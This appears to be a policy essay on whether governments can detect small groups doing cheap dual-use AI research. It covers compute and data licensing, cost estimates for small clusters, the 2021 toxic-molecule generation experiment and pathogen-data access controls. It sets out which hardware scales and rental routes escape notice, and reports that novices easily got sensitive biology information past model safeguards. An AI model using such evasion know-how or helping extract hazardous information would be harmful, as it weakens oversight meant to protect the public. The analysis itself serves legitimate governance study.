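# Can Governments Monitor Cheap Dual-Use AI Research by Small Groups?

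## Why cheap research is hard to monitor

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Genetics is a standard example. *Innovation's Darker Future* (Wittes, 2010), an essay on biosecurity and the US constitution, pointed out that studies of how genes can cure or prevent disease often also show how to cause it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. A program that finds security holes in software helps the software's owner close them, but it also helps thieves exploit them.

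Governments have controlled some dual-use work for decades, mostly work that needs expensive facilities. Research that a handful of people can do with a few computer chips and public data is harder to control. Some AI research is already done this way, and some writers have feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, could be too. The question is whether officials can find and constrain such research, and how much the search would reduce everyone else's privacy and civil liberties.

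### What AI research runs on

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, chips process a great deal of data and adjust the weights as they go. Running the finished model, called inference, means computing its answer to an input. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

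Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of chips as a policy tool, puts the number at perhaps a few dozen for a large model, and notes that adapting a trained model to a new purpose also costs much less than the original training. A small group can skip that original training by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) placed the best of these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The enormous training run, which is the conspicuous part of the work, will have taken place lawfully in another company's data centre some months before the group starts.

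### Four instruments

Governments have four main instruments for constraining research, and each has a familiar counterpart.

- **Inspection.** An official visits premises or examines records to see whether people are keeping the rules, without suspecting anyone of a particular crime. Hygiene officers do this in restaurant kitchens.
- **Licensing of compute.** Anyone who wants to buy, rent or use more than a certain amount of computing power needs official permission first, much as a customer in many countries must show a permit before a dealer may sell a gun.
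- **Licensing of data.** Researchers need permission to obtain or use a dataset. Hospitals commonly treat patient records this way, and release them only for approved studies.
- **Investigative powers.** Officials who suspect wrongdoing may search, intercept, question or demand records. A detective who takes away a suspect's laptop under a warrant is using them.

An inspector needs an address, a licensing office needs a seller or owner who can refuse, and a detective needs a suspect or at least a suspicion. Governments may have none of these when four people work in a rented flat with second-hand chips and data from the open internet.

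The two kinds of licence also differ in how easy they are to enforce. A chip is a physical object that does one job at a time, and whoever has it can disconnect a user. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that once a dataset or method is published, it is easy to copy, and copies keep circulating after the original host deletes the file. A data licence therefore has to come before publication to have much effect. Chips seem easier to control, but the same study advises governments to exclude small-scale computing from compute controls to limit the harms of those controls, including threats to personal privacy. It also lists a weakness of compute controls, which is that some narrow models have dangerous capabilities but need little compute. So even analysts who are sympathetic to compute controls would deliberately exempt small groups.

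### Why nuclear weapons programmes are easier to find

The usual comparison is with the atomic bomb. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which the public cannot buy, and making either requires large plants. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, adds that a bomb took billions of dollars and years to develop, which kept the capability in few hands. The US government also controlled the field from the start. According to Wittes, it restricted both the materials and the knowledge of how to use them because it believed the state's monopoly should be total.

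Biotechnology, by contrast, developed in public and mostly for medicine, with materials that Wittes calls "neither scarce nor expensive". It has also rapidly become cheaper and easier, which weakens any control that relies on the work being difficult. One team took three years to synthesise the poliovirus, publishing the result in 2002. The following year, a different group built a viral genome of comparable length in two weeks.

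Controls on nuclear proliferation are imperfect, even though monitors can look for uranium and concrete structures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the crisis over Iran's programme as a reminder that proliferation is "hardly a solved problem".

*The Tragedy of Productivity* calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it happens in software and training runs can be covert, but this seems too strong for the largest projects. The machines that train leading models contain tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields. A new site can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and an allocation of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which are data-centre AI chips made by Nvidia. Eight of these chips in their standard housing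 draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, a load on the scale of a town. Most data centres are easy to pick out on satellite images, though some might be underground or inside other industrial sites.

A single eight-chip machine draws about as much power as ten American homes, and no satellite will pick it out. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, Scher (2026) judges clusters of about this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Small users who rent computing power may also go undetected, because an official who can see a data centre from above cannot tell what its customers are computing unless the owner monitors them and reports it.

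### The dispute over secret development

In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) responded to the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to give up some lines of research altogether. He argued that no such ban could work, in large part because violations would be hard to detect. A nuclear bomb relies on few technologies, whereas many routes lead to advanced AI and researchers will probably find more. A bomb also takes substantial infrastructure and the resources of a state, while AI research "can be done in a garage", and institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it. McGinnis concluded that verifying a worldwide ban was a "nonstarter". He also doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents, given how much money the inventions might earn them.

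The economist James Miller took up the point two years later, in *Singularity rising* (2012). He argued that if any country could run a hidden programme without much risk of discovery, most countries would be tempted to cheat on a treaty, including those that would prefer that everyone abstain.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) recorded both arguments in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. They raised the dispute while discussing mass surveillance, which they thought ethically problematic and politically unlikely. They reasoned that the need for such extreme measures depends on how easy it is to build AGI in secret. They replied to McGinnis and Miller that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which less elaborate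 surveillance might plausibly detect.

The reply is brief and hedged twice, and the survey gives no evidence for it. A page later Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat, without objection, that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is much harder to detect, so they seem to have left the matter open.

Both arguments have held up since then, because they were about different kinds of work. The reply has held up well for the most capable general models, as the power bills show. The garage argument has held up for much of the other work, such as trying out a new method, adapting an open-weight model, or training a small model for one narrow task. Scher notes that practitioners report many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a researcher who wants to push the frontier must eventually run bigger tests and becomes easier to notice. This offers some reassurance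 about a secret superintelligence, but less about harmful tools, because a group building a tool that only has to work may never need the bigger tests.

The survey also describes a problem that better detection would not solve. Dangerous AGI has no clear definition, and attempts to distinguish it from ordinary narrow AI have failed. An official may find the flat, the chips and the code and still be unable to tell whether the ban covers the work.

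### Who might be hiding

Verification methods give one party good reason to believe that another is keeping a rule. Much of the literature on them is about detecting cheating by governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states spend billions of dollars on AI projects and might spend billions more on defeating the checks. Such states would be hard to monitor, and Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that rival states would find each other's progress harder to observe than some strategists suppose. But there are not many states, and their intelligence services already watch one another.

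Known companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are the easiest potential violators to monitor because they have offices, payrolls and businesses to lose. Governments can station auditors there, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, or require the companies to keep records and produce them on request. The difficulty is checking what a visible and generally law-abiding organisation does.

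A small group with no public profile is hard to monitor because it is hard to learn that it exists. Scher considers rogue academics and researchers with few resources, some driven by ideology, and expects them to advance frontier AI slowly, or through some wholly new approach, "if at all". That may well be right about the frontier, but it has little bearing on the misuse of methods that others have already published.

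Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Both probably work less well on a small group, which has few colleagues who might talk, little money to trace and few messages to intercept. Small groups can still expose themselves, because people who break rules out of conviction sometimes publish their results or hold events. Research also leaves notes and experiment logs, so a search can reveal a great deal once officials know whom to search. But the number of people a project needs may be falling. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, and reasons that once they are good enough, a secret project will need compute but no human experts.

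### Four questions for every case

Laws, hidden laboratories and surveillance programmes have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable.

1. *Does the work need something an outsider can see?* An enrichment plant is visible, and so is a 25-megawatt data centre. If the work needs nothing of the kind, officials must depend on informants, on intercepted messages or on luck.

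2. *Is there a seller or host who can be asked?* A chip dealer, a cloud company or the keeper of a restricted dataset can check a customer and refuse one. Second-hand hardware and downloaded weights may leave nobody to ask.

3. *Does an official have the legal power to look?* Somebody may notice a suspicious laboratory and still have no right to enter it, or no rule under which its work is an offence.

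4. *How many innocent people are watched in the process?* The answer depends on how well officials can narrow the search. Scher gives a range for the people relevant to frontier AI research, from thousands, if one counts the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, if one counts every software engineer, and settles on tens of thousands as reasonable. A small group that merely adapts an existing model could come from anywhere in the larger figure. Wittes saw the same problem in biology, where every student in a laboratory becomes a possible threat, and he doubted that it had a solution. The options he could see for governments were "intrusive, oppressive, and unlikely to do much good".

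## How much hardware new AI methods have needed

Scher's warning that nobody can reliably find every cluster of eight H100s matters only if people can do important research on a cluster that small. Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, was the first attempt to measure this. The study covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Barnett chose two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett identified 36 pretraining innovations that went into these two models and the three earlier ones they built on, and traced each to the paper that introduced it.

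For each paper, Barnett estimated the total number of operations in the experiments, in FLOP, and the hardware capacity, which is the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. A few chips can reach a large total if they run for long enough, so a high total does not require high capacity. To get the total, Barnett added up estimates of the compute used to train every model for the paper, including versions with a component removed to see how much it mattered. Some researchers supplied figures by correspondence. Barnett left a blank where a paper gave too little detail.

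The best-known example is the Transformer, the 2017 design that almost all current language models are based on. All the experiments in the original paper used about 4×10^19 FLOP in total and ran on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together, the eight chips had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
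| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into word fragments | 9×10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a model relate all parts of a text to each other at once | 4×10^19 | 0.08 |
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts the weights during training | 1.8×10^19 | 0.3 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the Transformer's main calculation faster | 6.2×10^20 | 2.5 |
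| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divide a compute budget between model size and data | 1.05×10^23 | Not given |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.9×10^23 | Not given |

Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed 18 of the 36 innovations, or half, under a legal cap of about 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett also gives about half for a hardware cap of eight H100s, but this figure is less well supported because only 23 of the entries list the hardware used. Of those, 14 fit within eight H100s. Nearly all the entries that don't list hardware used well over 10^21 FLOP, so their developers probably had larger clusters. If so, the true share is nearer 40%.

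A hardware cap also limits total compute less than it seems to, because the owner of a small machine can run it for a long time. Eight H100s running for a year at realistic efficiency perform about 10^23 FLOP, and 29 of the 36 innovations needed no more than that.

Nine of the innovations, a quarter of the list, needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Because the results are mathematically identical, researchers can check them with a few passes of data instead of training a whole model. But most of the nine are also methods for coordinating many chips, so researchers need many chips to test them. Five used the equivalent of 16 or more H100s, and one used about 480. A small group could rent that many for an hour for less than the price of a used car, if it found a provider willing to rent them out for so short a time.

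### The price of a small experiment

An example shows what 10^21 FLOP means in practice. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of this maximum.

- Eight chips then perform 8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2×10^15 operations per second.
- At that speed, 10^21 operations take about 312,500 seconds, or 87 hours.
- Eight chips for 87 hours makes roughly 700 chip-hours.

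In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One cloud company, Nebius, raised its price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At these rates, the experiment would cost about $1,900 to $3,100. At the same efficiency, all the experiments behind the Transformer would take three and a half hours and cost less than $80.

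A group that buys a server to avoid leaving its name with a cloud company has to pay much more than one that rents, at least until older chips get cheap. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* records an offer in China of 3.4 million yuan, or about half a million US dollars, for a complete H100 server. That is a single quote, and export controls may well push up prices in China.

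### Limits of the count

Barnett's totals include only published experiments. Most research involves many failed experiments, so the true totals are higher, perhaps much higher. The totals also leave out the earlier work each paper built on and later work that confirmed an innovation in larger models. They do not include innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept to themselves.

The totals may exceed what the research required, because companies with plenty of chips had little reason to conserve them. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller tests and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also thinks a strict cap could steer them towards methods that need less compute to develop and that work best in small systems. That would encourage the research that officials find hardest to detect.

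Companies produced most of the 36 innovations on the list. Only seven came from academic groups, although six of those seven needed less than 10^21 FLOP. Barnett has therefore shown how little hardware skilled, well-funded teams often used, but this doesn't directly show what a few people working from home could achieve.

Barnett also left out post-training, the later phase in which developers adapt a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason at length or do a particular job. This gap matters more for misuse, because a small group working with an open-weight model would do most of its work in this phase. Barnett suspects that post-training experiments have needed less compute than pretraining ones, but warns that this may change as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

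Researchers have been using more hardware over time. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and hardware capacity by about 2.1. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips cannot account for all of the growth. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That work would take a month and cost about $1.9 million at the October rental rate, which would rule out most small groups.

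I would not put much weight on this projection for monitoring purposes. <br>

The trend describes how much hardware researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since people with more chips tend to use more. Half the innovations also used less than the median, and those are the ones a small group would attempt. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures such as legal restrictions.

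### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Counting innovations ignores how much they differ in importance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which ones had made training more efficient. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if a new method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the compute. They replaced the components of a small Transformer, one at a time, with older equivalents and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components gave a gain of less than twofold. Even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, the total gain for small models was less than a hundredfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

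Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the same curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times. They attribute 88% of the overall improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply, to just two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws.

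The extrapolation is long. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a slightly different slope would change the result a lot. Other work supports the general pattern, however. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes. Some methods helped at both sizes, with a combined gain of up to 3.5. Others, which they had expected to need scale, made the smaller models worse and matched the standard method only as the models grew.

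A researcher with eight chips may therefore drop a method that would be valuable in a large model because it looks mediocre or even harmful in a small one. Small experiments can also hide a method's flaws. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a rule from 2020 that put too much of the compute budget into model size and too little into data. The rule was wrong partly because it was based on tests of small models, where it performs about as well as Chinchilla's rule. The difference appears only in larger models, and establishing the better rule took 10^23 FLOP.

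The Transformer depends heavily on scale, yet its inventors had good evidence for it on eight old chips. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the original translation results that it already needed at least 20 times less compute than the best rival. The inventors could not have measured how much larger that advantage would become. So a small group can sometimes find an important idea and see that it is good, but it usually needs a bigger cluster to find out how good.

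A small group could publish its idea and let a large company test it, as academics often do, but then the work would no longer be secret. It could also try to test the idea at a larger scale on someone else's machines. Scher suggests that inspectors could catch covert research at this stage by checking the training code on large, known clusters for unfamiliar methods.

Scale dependence also weakens one argument that small developers will soon catch up. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) modelled a developer who spends only $1,000 on each training run, and predicted that its models would eventually come close to the leading ones because extra compute brings diminishing returns. But they assumed that better algorithms help everyone equally. If the largest developers gain most from them, the gap should close more slowly. They also predicted much faster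 convergence for people who only run models that others have trained. Scale dependence is less of an obstacle there, because the large developer has already paid for the training.

### AI agents in place of staff

Research also takes people who know what to try. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, now do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports the company's caution that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

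The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a finished model to users. They also have trouble planning experiments and judging which results matter, and work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). A group of amateurs may miss many of the mistakes that an experienced researcher would catch.

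People still supply most of the ideas. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, credited every central idea to a person. Some of the researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

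AI agents probably reduce the number of skilled people a project needs, though so far they replace assistants more readily than the person in charge. Infobae reported that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers had some of the best tools in the world, but the answer suggests that a team of three might now manage what recently took five. A smaller team also has fewer people who might report the project.

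Using AI agents for research also leaves traces. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which is more than the whole 87-hour experiment would cost at the cheapest rental rate. A small group that bought this much agent labour would need an account with an AI company, which could see what the agents were doing. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own chips would avoid this, but it would have to use a somewhat weaker model. Scher points out that AI agents that do research are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

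Agents also do not remove the need for experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a September report in which OpenAI raised the possibility that compute may become the main constraint if skilled labour becomes cheap. Nobody outside the companies knows how tightly compute already limits research.

### What an outsider could see

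The power figures below assume that every cluster draws electricity at the same rate as a standard eight-chip machine, before cooling.

| H100s | Power | Research that fits | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | About half of Barnett's innovations | The chip seller or cloud host |
| 50 to 500 | 64 to 640 kW | Methods for training across many chips | The seller or host, and the electricity supplier |
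| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Barnett's projected median innovation for 2028 | The same, and probably whoever approves the power connection |
| 20,000 | 25 MW | Training and testing near the frontier | Planning authorities, grid operators and satellite analysts |

The last column applies to people who own their chips and keep them in their own building. When a customer rents chips, even 1,000 for a month, only the host can notice. For eight chips, the host sees a bill of about $1,900, which looks like any start-up's or university student's.

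## The drug-discovery experiment of 2021 and licences for biological data

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to a conference on weapons control to talk about how someone might misuse software like its own. Ekins, the company's chief executive, writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the researchers had never considered this before. They decided to answer the question by trying to misuse the software themselves.

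Their model proposes new molecules. It normally favours those that look useful as drugs and penalises those that look toxic, but for the experiment the team set it to favour toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, on a server the company already had, the model produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included many known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

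An outsider would have seen nothing unusual, because the company did the work on its ordinary equipment in less than a working day. There was also hardly anyone to question, since the training data came from a public database and the software resembled open-source programs that anyone can download. A colleague might have noticed. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the team's proposal for a hotline to report people who design toxic molecules for anything other than medicine, but three friends running a company together would be unlikely to report one another. The authorities learned of this experiment because the researchers announced it. Ekins lists a telephone call from the FBI among the reactions to the paper.

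The main law in the field is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. It forbids developing chemical weapons, but it defines them partly by their purpose and permits research on protection, which presumably covers a talk at a Swiss defence laboratory. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and weapons stores, and have no routine reason to look at a drug company's computers. Even an official with full legal powers would have had to work out what the researchers meant to do with the list, since the files would look the same whatever their intention.

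To stop the experiment, a data licence would have had to cover ordinary data on how molecules affect the body, which companies use to keep poisonous drugs off the market. A licence for data on known weapons would not have covered the project, because the training data did not include the nerve agents the model later generated. Under the broader licence, everyone who designs drugs by computer would have needed permission, and copies of the data would have remained in circulation anyway. Ekins has since suggested restricting access to the tools as well, through waiting lists or by letting people use a model only on its developer's servers. He also asks whether governments might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

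The company neither made nor tested any of the molecules. The toxicity figures are predictions, and nobody knows how many of the 40,000 would be as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the team withheld details and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already had enough chemical weapons. He has a point, since a group that wanted to poison people could start from a known agent, which it would still have to make. New molecules matter more to regulators, who often work from lists of known chemicals.

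### From a design to a laboratory

Making something dangerous takes practical skill, and one worry is that AI could give that skill to people who lack it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff trained everyone in safety and in how to use AI, but not in biology. The tasks imitated the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

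Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group made somewhat more progress. About 69% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely.

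The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also had an easier task than a real group would, because they did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and the AI companies' safety filters were off.

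The models are also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, so a repeat of the trial might produce a different result. But such trials are slow, so the evidence will probably always be a generation or two behind the newest models. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to the evaluation group METR (2026).

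AI already helps novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI answered biology problems 4.16 times as accurately as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

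Together, the two studies suggest that AI has done more to close the gap in knowledge than the gap in laboratory skill. This is some reason to control the laboratory step, where novices need supplies from other people and mostly fail. The studies are less reassuring about a small group with one trained biologist, since neither examined such a group.

### Why compute limits miss biological models

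The models in Hong's trial were general chatbots, whereas biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as genomes or protein structures. These tools predict how biological molecules will behave or propose new ones. Researchers use them to develop vaccines and drugs, but some could also help make a pathogen more dangerous.

Most of these tools are far smaller than language models, partly because a protein model only has to cover proteins. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes. Its developers trained it in four weeks on eight older chips, using at most 3.7×10^20 FLOP. The paper put the cost at about $10,000 in 2023. On eight H100s at 40% efficiency, the same run would take 32 hours and cost about $700 to $1,200 at October 2026 rental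 rates. Even the special threshold that the US government once set for biological models, which was much lower than the general one, was about 270 times RoseTTAFold's training compute.

A threshold low enough to cover RoseTTAFold would also cover a lot of ordinary research, including much of the language-model work that Barnett surveyed. To exempt work unrelated to biology, officials would have to find out what each customer was training.

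The developers are hard to regulate for other reasons too. In 2023 the White House could get voluntary promises from the leading language-model developers by approaching seven companies. But biological design tools come from universities and start-ups worldwide, many of which publish their models' weights so that other scientists can check and build on the work. Users can then remove any safeguards. Moulange and colleagues list 25 possible measures and consider seven especially promising, including tests for dangerous capabilities and identity checks on users. Identity checks work only if the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model remotely, though, which many academic developers do not want to do.

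To keep dangerous material out of the training data, some developers excluded data on certain viruses when they trained ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model. Both models did noticeably worse on tasks involving such viruses. But someone else can put the data back. Another group of researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it improved at predicting their features. Further training is cheap, so the main thing a small group needs is the data.

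### Graded access to pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling such data before it becomes public. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
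| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the host logs |
| 2 | How viruses that threaten animals reach new hosts or escape detection | Users whose identity the host has verified |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular project, inside a secure system |
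| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who have passed a prior screening, inside a secure system |

The proposal would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data and leave the rest open, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with one of the proposal's authors.

At the upper levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure system that holds the data, rather than receive a copy, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example on the OpenSAFELY platform in England. But nobody has yet used such a system for large-scale AI training, and scientists might have to leave the weights of any model they trained on the most hazardous data on the system.

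Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, including private laboratories, whereas many earlier American research rules applied only to people who took government money.

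The plan covers only newly created data, which is its most important feature for a small group working in private. Data that is already public would stay public. This makes the plan much easier to enforce, since nobody has to track down old copies, but the plan can only limit what models learn in future. It would have made no difference to the 2021 experiment, which used existing data on chemicals. The plan is a bet that the most useful data for future models does not exist yet and will take expensive laboratory work to produce. If so, a few institutions will hold that data, and a small group would have to ask them for it.

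Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, such as how well they bind to human cells, and cannot predict these from genetic sequences alone. This assumption could be wrong. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive. If larger models get good at this, the restricted data will matter less, because huge numbers of sequences are already public.

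### Objections from open science

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. This somewhat overstates their agreement. The researchers, who had gathered for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, supported controls on data in general. The specific limits appeared later in a companion *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026).

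Pandemics are the hardest case for the proposal. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia praises the plan but asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when scientists needed data on the new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers most of the objection, but officials may not know in the early weeks of a new disease whether the outbreak is significant. Earlier restrictions might also have limited useful research on related viruses.

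Delay is a more ordinary problem. The US National Institutes of Health already runs committees that decide who may see human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that scientists find some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Their proposal includes deadlines and an appeals process to avoid these problems, but a new board with a small staff could easily fall behind too. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes the usual policy for publicly funded research, which favours open data with exceptions for matters such as privacy. The proposal runs against that policy.

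An early-2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional raised the more fundamental objection that a government could keep dangerous data and models from a determined attacker only by removing them from the internet altogether, which would take something like China's online censorship. That seems right for data that is already public, and it is a good argument for the decision to leave that data alone. The objection is weaker for a new dataset that has never left a secure server, although one leak would make that dataset as hard to control as public data.

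The loss of privacy would affect few people but could be serious for them. At level 3, the proposed safeguards include recording how users type and move the cursor, to detect impostors. Level 4 adds facial recognition. Both measures are intrusive for a virologist who has done nothing wrong. But unlike people under general surveillance, the virologist would know about the monitoring and could choose other work.

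China already licenses a different kind of biological data. Organisations need government approval for international research that uses Chinese human genetic material, and rules published in November 2026 tightened the system, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. The system is meant to control what foreigners can obtain, so it offers little evidence about pathogen research. It does show that people can evade licensing even in a country with extensive surveillance powers. In 2025 Chinese customs broke up a smuggling ring that had exported more than 100,000 blood samples.

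The United States has no comparable licence for pathogen data. Two sets of bills introduced in September 2026 would have the government protect biotechnology facilities and genetic databases from attack (Legal 500, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure*, 2026), but would not require scientists to get permission to use the data.

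### Checking orders for DNA

Governments could instead leave the data and models alone and control the step where a design becomes a physical product. Short of inspecting laboratories, the most developed way to do this is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies, though some make it themselves with benchtop machines.

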